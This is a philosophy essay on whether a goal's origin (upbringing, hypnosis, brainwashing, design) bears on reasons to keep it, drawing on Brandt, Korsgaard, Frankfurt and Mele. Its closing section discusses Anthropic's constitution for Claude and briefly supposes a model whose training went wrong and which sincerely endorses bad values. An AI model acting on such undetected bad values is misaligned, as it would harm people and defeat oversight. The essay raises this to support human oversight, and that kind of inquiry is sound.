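Katia Vavova, in "Debunking Evolutionary Debunking" (2014), uses this point against the global argument. To show that we are probably mistaken about morality, we need some idea of what morality is like, but we have none if we set aside all our moral beliefs, as the debunker asks. Ines can avoid this problem because only one of her goals is in question. She can still rely on her views about friendship, pain and honest work, as long as the hypnotist didn't change them.

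### From beliefs to goals

Kahane's schema, like Cohen's argument about the twins, applies to a goal only through a belief that supports the goal. But people can be devoted to something without such a belief.

Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, extends debunking to desires, emotions and even concepts. In one of his examples, someone at a party wants to dance like a chicken and learns that an entertainer hypnotised him into wanting to. In another, someone learns that he prefers a brand only because of clever marketing. In both cases, the discovery seems to make the desire less rational to keep. Schechter is interested in the effect of learning about an origin, so the origin need not be real. If a practical joker persuaded Ines that a hypnotist had given her the goal, she would have the same grounds for doubt as if it were true, although nothing about the vineyard or her past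 had changed.

Saying that an irrelevant influence produced the desire doesn't adequately explain these cases. Schechter rejects a similar principle for beliefs, because nearly everything we believe has irrelevant causes. He once looked in his fridge because he was peckish and saw that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but he was justified in believing what he saw. So it isn't enough for Ines to realise that with other parents she would have wanted something else.

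Instead, Schechter thinks that learning the origin of a mental state debunks it by making it harder to explain how the person could have come to have a fitting one. "Fitting" roughly means correct. A belief is fitting if it is true, and a fear is fitting only if there is danger. Suppose you learn about one of Jupiter's moons from an eminent astrobiologist and then find out that she enjoys misleading people who aren't scientists. You can no longer explain how you came to have true beliefs about the moon. Your beliefs may still be true, since she may have been honest with you.

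To apply this to a goal, we need to know what makes a goal fitting. Followers of Hume may answer that nothing does, because an ultimate desire, a desire for something for its own sake, is never rational or irrational. If so, its origin can't debunk it. Whether desires can be irrational is still disputed. Hubin opens *Irrational Desires* by remarking that desires can be crazy and asking whether they can be irrational. Schechter thinks some are, such as an ultimate desire to build and maintain the fourth largest ball of twine on the East Coast.

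He tentatively suggests that an ultimate desire is fitting only if it is authentically due to the person who has it, or ratified by her, and perhaps only if satisfying it wouldn't badly damage her life or have great disvalue. He also mentions a simpler proposal, that a desire is fitting if what the person desires is good. If a fitting goal is one worth having, the hypnotist's involvement is only evidence about whether Ines's goal is fitting. The hypnotist may have chosen well, and she can find out by looking at the vineyard. But if a fitting goal has to be authentically hers, her history can be part of what makes it fitting or unfitting.

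The authenticity condition also needs careful wording, because Ines's parents shaped her wishes too. Schechter says in a note that it is important not to classify attitudes people get from testimony or training as unfitting. So his account doesn't by itself explain why hypnosis is worse than an upbringing. To explain that, we first need a view of which influences leave a goal one's own.

### A principle that rules out objections from origin

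Kelley's *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics* defends a principle that seems to contradict Schechter's view. According to the Principle of Normative Motivational Neutrality, how a logically consistent desire, aim or preference arose in a person cannot by itself show that it is unjustified for her. Nor can facts about its object, unless considering them would affect her motivation.

For Kelley, a desire is justified to the extent that it would survive, or result from, adequate consideration of the facts. Consideration is adequate when the person has reasoned correctly and attended to the facts for long enough that no further fact, inference or attention would change her mind. One fact Ines has to consider is the hypnotist's role in her devotion. If learning about it would end her devotion, and nothing else she could learn would restore it, the goal is unjustified for her. But if she would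 remain just as devoted, the goal's origin is no objection to keeping it.

This means that a brutal goal could be justified for someone who remained set on it after considering everything. Kelley accepts this as a logical possibility and answers with a dilemma for anyone who simply defines brutality as unjustified. If the definition has no connection with what could motivate the brutal person, he can ask why he should care about being unjustified. If we add that a justified act must be one that an informed person would choose, we can guarantee that brutality is never justified, but not that it is unjustified, because it may be neither. This reply is about the content of goals, but Kelley could say something similar about origins. Anyone who defines a justified goal as one that no hypnotist implanted still has to explain why Ines should care whether her goals are justified in that sense.

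Whether Kelley and Schechter really disagree depends on what makes a goal fitting:

| View | Ines's parents taught her the goal | A hypnotist implanted the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Schechter's account, if a fitting goal is one worth having | Not debunked if her parents were good judges of what is worth having | Debunked, unless he chose it for its worth or she has other evidence of its worth |
| Schechter's account, if a fitting goal must also be authentically hers | Depends on whether this kind of teaching leaves the goal her own | Debunked even if the goal is good, unless her ratifying it is enough |
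| Kelley's principle | Justified if it would survive adequate consideration | Justified if it would survive adequate consideration |

In the first row, the origin counts against the goal only when combined with other views about what is worth having and who can recognise it. This is compatible with Kelley's principle, which forbids only objections that rest *solely* on the origin. In the second row, a goal could be unfitting simply because a hypnotist implanted it, which would conflict with Kelley's principle. Someone who feels that hypnosis is objectionable even when the goal is excellent has to reject the principle or explain the feeling another way.

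### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) offers a way to criticise desires without first deciding which ones are good. Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would disappear when the person repeatedly brought the relevant facts to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at appropriate times, and as rational otherwise. He called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt excluded rewards, evaluative language, artificially induced relaxation and the influence of anyone's prestige because each could introduce outside values.

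The test applies to intrinsic desires, which a person would still have if she ignored the likely consequences of getting what she wanted. So it covers Ines's devotion to the vineyard for its own sake, but not a wish to keep it only for the income. To take the test, she would have to picture pruning at sixty on a freezing January morning and consider what she could do with the neighbour's money. She would also remind herself how her parents or the hypnotist gave her the goal.

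Brandt used the psychology of learning to identify four ways in which desires commonly go wrong:

- A desire may depend on a false belief. Ines might love the land because she thinks her family has always owned it, when her grandfather won it at cards.
- People may pass on an attitude that they never formed from experience of the thing itself. Her parents may have taught her to despise office work without having met anyone who did it.
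- A desire may generalise from untypical examples. One dreadful crossing in a storm may have put her off the sea for good.
- Early deprivation may exaggerate a desire. If the family once nearly lost the farm, she may want security far more than she otherwise would.

In each case, the desire's origin gives Ines a reason to suspect that it wouldn't survive exposure to the facts. But whether the desire is rational depends on whether it would survive, whether its history is good or bad.

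### Objections to the test

A desire can survive Brandt's procedure because it is well founded or because it is hard to change. Brandt accepted that some desires may resist the procedure because people learned them so firmly when young, and that his definition counts these desires as rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake, since an alcoholic who has lost his job and family and still can't stop drinking would have a rational desire to drink. This is awkward for Ines, who wants to know whether her childhood gave her a goal worth keeping, because the more thoroughly her parents trained her, the more likely her goal is to pass.

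Sennett suggests that Brandt should have used three categories. A desire would be irrational if learning the facts weakened it, rational if learning them created or strengthened it, and neither if learning them had no effect. If nothing Ines learned affected her devotion, that would then not count in its favour, which seems more accurate.

Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, compares two readings of the test and draws a parallel with John Stuart Mill's claim that people who know two pleasures can tell which is higher. On what she calls the elite reading, a desire survives because informed people recognise it as rational. On the democratic reading, surviving the test makes a desire rational. Brandt chose the democratic reading, which avoids assuming that some desires are better than others but leaves him with little to say about a desire that information doesn't change. For him, a fact is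 relevant only if it affects the desire. So if a drinker reads what alcohol does to the liver and wants oblivion as much as before, the medical facts are irrelevant to whether his desire is rational.

The test might also count too many desires as irrational. Brandt realised that almost any learned liking, even affection for one's mother, might conceivably weaken if a person kept reminding herself how she had acquired it. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper replies that this is no real distinction, since what "would actually" happen is still hypothetical. But the distinction seems real. A sugar lump in a dry cupboard would dissolve in water and a pebble wouldn't, though we can conceive of either dissolving. Brandt's harder problem is that nobody is likely to repeat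 the reminders long enough to find out what would happen.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, raises a problem about vividness. The same fact can be represented vividly in many ways, and these can affect us differently. If Ines reads a full account of what ten more years of pruning would do to her back, she may stay devoted, but a film of the same ten years might make her want to sell. The account and the film are both accurate, and Brandt's definition doesn't specify which should count.

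Velleman also objects to redefining "good" as what a person would desire after this procedure while expecting the word to keep its role in guiding choice. Ines can accept that the goal would survive and still ask why that should matter to her. Brandt's answer is that irrational desires get in the way of other things we want, as when someone with an irrational fear of going outside longs for a holiday in the Bahamas. Piper notes that Brandt's reasons all appeal to the person's own interests. She also finds that the test relies on the assumption that reflection is better than spontaneity. She thinks this assumption is unobjectionable, but it means even Brandt's procedure depends on a prior view of what is valuable.

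Loeb (1995) places Brandt's proposal among "full-information" theories, which explain a person's good in terms of what she would want if she knew enough. In Peter Railton's version, we ask what a fully informed Ines, free of errors in reasoning, would want her actual self to want. This suits her question better, because she wants advice for the person she is now. But if the theory behind it is false, this test, like Brandt's, doesn't show whether she has a reason to keep the goal. Picturing every possible frost might make her lose heart, but that wouldn't show that the vineyard wasn't worth keeping.

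### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to introduce adaptive preferences, which change to fit what a person can get. Elster worries about cases where this happens without the person's awareness, not cases where someone deliberately trains himself to want less, as a Stoic does.

Suppose that at nineteen Ines longed to go to sea, but her parents couldn't spare her. Within a year, boats bored her and she loved the vines. If she now believes that life at sea is dull, the debunking schema applies, because her parents' need for help has nothing to do with what sailing is like. But if she has no such belief and has simply stopped wanting to go, it is harder to find a mistake.

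Elster suggests a partial test. If someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped their desire. The neighbour's offer gives Ines this freedom, and if she still prefers the vineyard, she passes. Yet a preference that began as an adjustment to a constraint could become a habit and outlast the constraint. Passing the test is some evidence that Ines isn't merely making the best of things, but it doesn't show what she would have wanted if she had always been free to leave.

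Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and distinguishes the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. Martha Nussbaum, who takes the problem of adaptive preferences very seriously, points out that most people give up childhood dreams such as becoming a great opera singer, and that this is often good. If Ines had pined for the sea for twenty years, she still would not have had it, and she would have taken little pleasure in the vines.

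On the other hand, a girl who always gets less to eat than her brothers may come to think she needs less. Her preference and the would-be singer's both adapted to what was available, so adaptation alone can't explain why hers is worse. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) explains the difference by what people need to flourish. The girl's preference is bad for her because she needs the food. This seems right, but it means we have to know something about what is good for her before we can conclude from her history that her preference is suspect.

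### Genealogies that vindicate

Learning where a value came from can also increase our confidence in it. In *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, Queloz (2018) defends genealogies (explanations of how something originated) that justify keeping a practice. People already base some claims to authority on origins. A democratic decision is legitimate because of how people reached it, and Catholic clergy trace their spiritual authority back to the Apostles. If the history is false, the claim loses its support.

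Other practices don't rest on such a claim, but their history may show what need they meet. Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) begins with people who depend on each other for information. They need others to take care to form true beliefs and report them honestly, so it makes sense for them to value accuracy and sincerity. This is a simplified model of a problem people still have, not a claim about what happened at a particular date. Williams then adds historical detail.

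Ines could tell a similar story about devotion to land. New vines take several years to bear a proper crop, and the best wine may come from vines that someone's grandparents planted. In a valley where nobody could count on contracts or credit, few people would do such slow work unless they cared about the land for its own sake. If the need for this work is real and worth meeting, and devotion still meets it better than the alternatives, the story supports keeping the devotion.

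Queloz holds that we can infer a practice's present function from its original one only if the original conditions still hold. He is answering Nicholas Smyth's objection to Philip Kitcher's account of morality. Smyth objected that the account explains how rules helped groups of 50 to 150 people, who would expect to meet each other again, whereas modern societies are far larger. Queloz replies that a genealogy can avoid this problem by starting from needs that people have in any society. But Ines's story is about one valley, and if long leases and bank loans now persuade people who care nothing for the place to plant vines, devotion may no longer be needed.

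A genealogy may also give no reason for or against a practice. Queloz calls such a practice rationally contingent and argues that this is no objection to it, because nobody chooses their values from a standpoint free of history. So if Ines learned that her family grew vines rather than olives because a pedlar happened to have cuttings, she would have no reason to love the vines less.

For Queloz, even a successful vindication shows only that a *community* has reason to cultivate the practice. The valley may need some people devoted to the land, just as it needs a midwife, without needing Ines to be one of them. If she is the only person left who will look after the old vines, that need gives her a reason to stay, and it would do so even if a hypnotist had given her the goal.

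## Whether endorsing a goal after learning its origin settles the matter

Suppose Ines learns exactly how she came to love the vineyard, thinks it over for a month and finds that she still stands behind her goal. She may feel that this closes the question. The principle would be:

*If someone knows how her goal arose and still endorses it on reflection, she has a reason to keep it.*

Endorsing a goal takes more than having it, since a man can be bent on humiliating a rival and ashamed of wanting to. A goal can also pass Brandt's test without being endorsed, because a craving may persist after someone has considered every relevant fact, even though they wish it gone.

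We can understand the principle in two ways. Ines's endorsement may be only evidence that the goal is worth keeping, as her parents' choice of it might be. Or her endorsement may itself create her reason to keep it.

### A justification that survives the truth

Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) holds that endorsement is the source of reasons. She starts from the worry that the true explanation of our moral beliefs might not support them. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, claimed ironically that politicians had invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard accepts that this might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices arose, but she thinks we wouldn't stay committed to them if we believed it. Nobody would give up what she most wants just because a politician wanted her to be docile. A justification therefore has to be one people can still accept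 when they know where their values came from.

In one of Korsgaard's examples, a rich man has died and left his money to medical research. His lawyer then finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she could secretly destroy it. She hates the idea, but she has read Hume and believes that she disapproves of injustice only because unjust acts usually do harm, which destroying the will would not. She might still feel too much self-hatred to go through with it. Korsgaard would still count this as a failure of justification, because the lawyer would cure herself of the feeling if she could. Ines would be in the same position if giving up the vineyard felt like treachery and she wished it didn't.

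Korsgaard thinks this problem arises only for creatures that can reflect. Other animals act on their desires, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Korsgaard holds that if the person endorses the desire on reflection, it is a reason. She says the word "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success".

But Ines needs a standard to reflect by, or she could keep asking for further reasons forever. Korsgaard takes the standard from Kant and asks whether the person could will the principle of acting on this desire as a law for herself. The answer depends partly on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Most people have several, such as being someone's friend or belonging to a religion. An identity gives a person reasons, and also obligations, by ruling out what she couldn't do without ceasing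 to be that person. If Ines thinks of herself as the keeper of her family's land, she has a reason to get up at four to light the frost burners and perhaps an obligation to refuse the neighbour's offer.

This gives Ines reasons to act as the keeper of the land while she thinks of herself that way, but she is asking whether to go on thinking of herself that way. Korsgaard accepts that her argument so far doesn't settle which identity a person should have, but she then argues that one identity is not optional. Human beings can't act without some practical identity, so anyone who acts must value being a creature that needs one, which means valuing humanity. She makes a similar point about communitarians, who say that people need ties to particular communities. That reason applies to all human beings, so a communitarian who gives it is no longer speaking only from within his own community. Likewise,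 if Ines defends her goal by saying that people need roots, she has given a reason for having roots somewhere, and her imaginary twin has roots too, among the boatbuilders.

G. A. Cohen raised a harder case in his published comments on these lectures: a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself if he shrank from some hideous act the code required. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso is in a sense obligated to perform the act, but that he also has a deeper obligation to give up the role, which he would discover if he reflected far enough. So even in her view, endorsing a goal can give a person reasons to act, and the person can still have a stronger reason to stop endorsing it.

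### Asking why one should be an agent

Korsgaard's theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms bind us because following them is part of being an agent. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) and *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) defend constitutivism against an objection by David Enoch. Enoch imagines someone who grants that agents must constitute themselves in the way Korsgaard describes, but who sees no reason to be an agent and is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks the aim of constituting itself. The rules of chess determine which moves are correct, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. Enoch thinks the norms of agency similarly have authority only over those who have a reason to be agents, and that constitutivism can't supply that reason.

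Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. Everyone who takes part in any other activity is already exercising agency. And a chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth her time, but nobody can stop being an agent to consider whether agency is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is itself an exercise of agency. A sceptic who demands a reason to be an agent is therefore already exercising the agency he claims not to care about. People can choose to end their agency, as in suicide, but they deliberate about it as agents. Ferrero denies that this is viciously circular, because someone who asks whether to be an agent follows the standards of practical reasoning provisionally and might find that they don't support being one.

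Silverstein thinks agency is not inescapable, since people escape it every night by falling asleep. He argues that having to act in order to stop being an agent doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to stand up before leaving his office doesn't make the office a prison. He also thinks that agents can sensibly ask whether to go on being agents, as a soldier does who considers throwing himself on a grenade. He defends constitutivism by arguing that questions about what we have reason to do make sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* goes further, arguing that the nature of agency could ground reasons for agents even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

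These are good replies to someone who doubts that agents as such have any reasons. But Ines isn't asking whether to be an agent. For her, being the keeper of the family's land is more like playing chess, because she can consider that role from outside and leave it while remaining an agent. Ferrero says he is not trying to show which substantive norms follow from agency. Unless someone can show that agency itself gives such a particular identity its authority, she can accept constitutivism and still sell the vineyard.

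### Ann and Beth

Harry Frankfurt gives another account of when a desire is a person's own. Someone who wants to smoke may want that desire not to move him, or he may want it to move him and have no reservations, in which case he is wholeheartedly behind it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as writing that, so far as such a person's responsibility is concerned, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt's only added condition is that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. Theories like his are structural because they consider only how someone's attitudes are arranged now.

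Alfred Mele's best-known counterexample is in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher who values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann, so he has psychologists study Ann without asking either woman. Brainwashers then implant Ann's values in Beth overnight and erase Beth's competing values. Beth wakes up, reflects on her life and wholeheartedly endorses it.

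Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, argues that no structural theory can distinguish cases like these, because the two women's present minds need not differ. Historical theories can, since they make autonomy, or self-government, depend partly on how a person acquired her attitudes. Frankfurt apparently responds that no distinction is needed. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also argues that how someone acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility.

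John Christman's original theory is historical. As quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), it counts a person as autonomous with respect to a desire only if she didn't resist its development when attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance also can't be due to irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. The old Beth would presumably have fought the brainwashers, so her new values fail this test. The test is harder to apply to childhood, since many four-year-olds resist having their teeth brushed but few would resist stories about a vineyard.

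Christman later changed the test to whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude after sustained critical reflection on how it arose. This is closer to what Ines did during her month of thinking. Weimer objects that the answer depends on the person's present attitudes, which Ann and Beth share. If Beth now cares about philosophy above all, she may be grateful to the dean. The original test relies on Beth's judgment before the brainwashing, and the revised test on her judgment afterward. Either choice needs defending, because the earlier and later Beth would each judge the other's values by her own.

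Historical theories also need not require everyone's values to have a good history. Mele imagines Athena, who is magically created as an adult with a full set of values and the ability to shed any of them. If Athena is possible, he thinks, her initial values may be her own. He therefore argues only that certain histories rule out responsibility for an action. In one such history, someone's long-standing values are suddenly reversed without her consent, and the new values control what she does.

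Not every implanted attitude seems to have this effect. Phil, another of Mele's characters, spends his weekends doing good works but believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects most readers to find it hard to deny that Phil is responsible for his good deed. Ines's case falls between the two, since her hypnotist implanted a major goal but may have left her other values alone.

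### Autonomy, wrongs and reasons

Mele's definition of a historical view of responsibility closely resembles the variation test. It holds an agent's internal condition and her action fixed, changes how she came to be in that condition, and asks whether she is still responsible. But responsibility isn't the same as having a reason to keep one's values. When people react to Ann and Beth, they may be answering any of these questions:

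- Is Beth autonomous with respect to her new values?
- Did the dean and the brainwashers wrong her?
- Does she have a reason to keep the values?

Many people would say that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. That Beth was wronged is even easier to accept, and those who think Frankfurt is right about autonomy can accept it too. *1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019)* suggests, in a note on a manipulated woman named Beth, that such treatment seems to undermine her autonomy or use her as a mere means. Neither verdict tells Beth what to do with her values now, as some further cases show:

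| Person | Is she autonomous with respect to the attitude? | Did someone wrong her? | Does she have a reason to keep the attitude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who came to value philosophy above all in the ordinary way | Yes | No | Yes, if this life suits her and the work is worthwhile |
| Beth, with the same values implanted overnight | No, on historical theories | Yes | She has the same reasons as Ann, as far as the work and her present character go |
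| A cruel woman whom brainwashers made kind overnight | No, on historical theories | Probably | Yes, because of the people she would otherwise hurt |
| A researcher who made herself want heroin and could still shed the desire | Yes | No | No, once she learns how dangerous it is |

The last case adapts one that Weimer takes from Mele. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin to experience addiction directly. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous but can't get rid of her desire for heroin. Mele says she developed the desire autonomously but is no longer autonomous with respect to having it. In the table's version she can still get rid of it, so she also meets that further condition. The desire is as much her own as Ann's love of philosophy, but she still ought to drop it.

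We could connect the first question to the third with another bridge principle, such as "People have a reason to live by values that are their own." If this is true, Ann has a reason that Beth lacks. But Beth would still have whatever other reasons favour a life of philosophy.

Suppose the brainwashers offer to restore her old values. If she used to put her children first and now neglects them, she has a strong reason to accept, because her children need her. She would have the same reason if she had lost interest in them gradually, through ambition. If she had no family and used to spend her evenings doing crosswords, her reason to accept would be much weaker, even though the dean would have wronged her just as much. He would still owe her an apology, and perhaps the chance to change back.

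### Whether the process chose its own judge

Beth endorses her values after full reflection, but this is hardly reassuring, because the brainwashers gave her the standards she uses to reflect. Some defenders of structural theories suggest that people like Beth can't critically examine values that others implanted in them. Weimer replies that the brainwashers can leave this ability intact but make the new values so central that Beth uses them to judge everything else and seldom questions the values themselves.

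Korsgaard mentions an old joke about a child who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hates the stuff. Beth's endorsement may be like this. If she says she is glad to love philosophy because otherwise she would waste her time on lesser things, she already needs Ann's values to call those things lesser.

Korsgaard also finds in Hume a general test for a faculty of judgement, which is whether it approves of itself when it examines its own workings. Hume thought our moral sense passes, since it approves of the sympathy it comes from, whereas reasoning loses confidence in itself the longer it examines itself. But Francis Hutcheson, who may have given Hume the idea, contrasts a moral sense that approves of benevolence with one that approves of malice. The second would presumably approve of its own malicious workings, so it seems it would pass too.

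If endorsement is evidence, its strength depends on how much more likely Ines is to endorse a worthwhile goal than a worthless one. Suppose that before reflecting she thinks the vineyard is as likely as not to be worth her devotion. If she would endorse a worthwhile goal four times out of five and a worthless one only once in five, then endorsing it should raise her confidence from one half to four fifths. But if the hypnotist also made her approve of whatever he implanted, she would endorse the goal whether or not it was worthwhile, and her confidence should remain at one half however long she reflected.

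If endorsement is the source of reasons, there may be no further fact about the goal's worth that Ines could miss. But then a hypnotist who implants both a goal and a lasting approval of it gives her a reason to keep the goal. This is the bootstrapping objection again, except that a stranger creates the reason. Korsgaard can exclude cruel goals by appealing to the value of humanity, but that doesn't exclude harmless ones. Someone who wakes up loving chess, and glad to love it, does seem to have a reason to play. The natural explanation is that she will enjoy it, which would be true even if she had never reflected on her love of chess.

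Treating endorsement as the source of reasons raises a further difficulty. If her brother asks Ines why she endorses her goal, she will probably talk about the wine, the people who work for her and the pleasure of pruning on a clear day, rather than reply that she endorses it. If these are good reasons, she had them before she finished reflecting. If she can offer no such reasons, her endorsement looks like the whim she had at breakfast, except that she has held it for longer.

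### What Ines can do about it

The process that produced a goal rarely shapes the whole mind that judges it, so Ines can still judge the vineyard by whatever values the hypnotist left alone. Korsgaard describes Hume's defence of morality in a similar way. People can question morality from the standpoint of self-interest and self-interest from the standpoint of morality, and Hume thought that morality held up from both standpoints. When standards with different histories agree, a single process is less likely to explain the agreement.

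An ordinary upbringing makes this harder, because the parents who taught Ines to love the vineyard also taught her what a good life is. But she also learned from teachers, friends, and books her parents never opened, and her brother, who grew up in the same house, thinks she should sell. Beth has less to work with, since the brainwashers erased everything that competed with her new values, but she could still read her old letters and talk to the people who remember what she used to care about.

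Ines could also try living differently, and from a season on a boat she would learn things about life at sea that she can't learn by thinking about it in the vineyard. Korsgaard reports Bernard Williams's view that when cultures really confront each other, people may lose confidence in their own values and stop using the concepts that express them. Her example is masculinity and femininity. People who turned against these ideals mostly complained that they stunted everyone's growth, not that they were false. So experiencing another way of life can change the standards a person uses to judge a goal, as well as the judgment itself.

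However, the test isn't neutral, because Ines would judge the boat with a vine-grower's tastes and compare something she does superbly with something she had just begun to learn. If she still preferred the vineyard after a fair trial, her preference would be better evidence than before, but a bad first month at sea would show very little.

Finally, nobody chooses their first values. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, suggests that we might have had no values at all if our culture, family and friends had not shaped them. Hutcheson also argued that we can judge our ways of judging only from an evaluative point of view, because we have no point of view outside all of them. If endorsement counted only when other people had not influenced the person's standards, no one's endorsement would count, including her brother's endorsement of selling.

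This answers the complaint that Ines's standards came from outside her, but not the complaint that a particular influence has made them unreliable. Ann and Beth both have values they didn't originally choose, but Ann had years to test and revise hers against other things she cared about, while Beth acquired hers overnight as she slept. Ines still has to ask which of them she resembles. If she has tested her goal in the ways available to her and found nothing wrong, she can reasonably conclude that she may keep it. Whether she has a positive reason to keep it depends on what she found in its favour.

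### People made to serve

Beth had other values before the brainwashers replaced them. Some philosophers have asked about beings who never had other values, because their makers designed them to want to serve.

Steve Petersen defends making artificial people who want to serve in "The Ethics of Robot Servitude" (2007) and "Designing People to Serve" (2012). Suppose engineers could build an artificial person who mattered morally as much as any human being and loved doing laundry. It would spend its days doing what it most wanted, and nobody would force it. Petersen points out that humans didn't choose their basic desires either, since natural selection produced them. If an evolved desire can be part of a good life, the fact that a desire came from a designer doesn't by itself show that acting on it is bad for the one who has it.

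This comparison seems right up to a point, but natural selection doesn't benefit from what people want, whereas the laundry robot's owner gets clean shirts. That difference may matter a great deal to whether he exploits the robot, but it matters less to whether the robot has a reason to keep its goal. If lightning had assembled an identical robot by accident, it would enjoy ironing just as much and, as far as enjoyment goes, would have the same reason to continue.

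In "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a more troubling case, a conscious space probe designed to want to dive into the Sun and send back data as it dies. They argue that if an artificial being has the moral standing of a human, its makers should design it to appreciate its own value and leave it free to explore other values and reject theirs.

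The probe could read its design documents and still endorse its mission, so it satisfies the principle we started with. But if its makers designed it to care too little about its own life, its endorsement is no more reliable than a reading from a scale set to show too little weight. Whether it should give up its goal then depends on how much its life and the data are worth. A designer without these faults might have built a probe with the same mission for a good reason, such as warning a city of a solar storm, and that probe might be right to go.

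In "Against Willing Servitude" (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing artificial beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Mele's objection to Beth's brainwashing doesn't establish this, because it relies on the brainwashers having suddenly overturned values she had held for years. A newly made servant, like Athena, has no earlier values to overturn. To show that its makers violate its autonomy, we need another account of what autonomy requires, perhaps one on which nobody may control so much of what another person will want.

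If Bales is right, people shouldn't make such servants, and a servant that discovers its history may have a serious complaint. But it still has to decide what to do next. A robot that has tried other kinds of work and still prefers laundry might have good reason to keep its goal and to demand wages.

### A published claim about trained values

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude AI models, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. Anthropic compares Claude's character, which emerged through training, to human character, which emerges through people's nature, environment and experiences. It notes that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude's attitudes can be a coherent, rational and endorsed expression of who Claude is. It presents the origin of Claude's values in training as compatible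 with those values being Claude's own.

The comparison with human beings supports the claim that values from training aren't automatically someone else's. It doesn't show that any particular kind of training leaves a model's values its own, since Beth's character also came from somewhere. On a structural theory like Frankfurt's, whether the values are the model's own depends on whether they fit together and whether the model endorses them, assuming it has attitudes of the relevant kind. On a historical theory, it also depends on how the training worked. Mele's argument about reversed values might apply if later training suddenly overturned values that a model had already formed and was responsible for, but it wouldn't apply to the values a model first acquired.

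Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. This conclusion is correct if a model would probably have endorsed a worse document after similar training. Disagreement could be more informative because the training pushes toward endorsement, and Anthropic says it wants to know where Claude disagrees.

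Anthropic also doesn't rely entirely on endorsement. It wants Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, even if Claude doesn't accept the arguments for doing so. Those arguments are based on the risk that training has gone wrong without anyone, including the model, noticing. A model with bad values might sincerely endorse those values, so its endorsement couldn't rule out that risk.

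Even if Claude's values are its own, it doesn't follow that Claude has reason to keep them, just as it didn't follow that the researcher had reason to keep her desire for heroin. The case for honesty, for example, has to come from what it does for people who rely on what others tell them. People can assess that case without knowing how anyone, human or artificial, came to value honesty.
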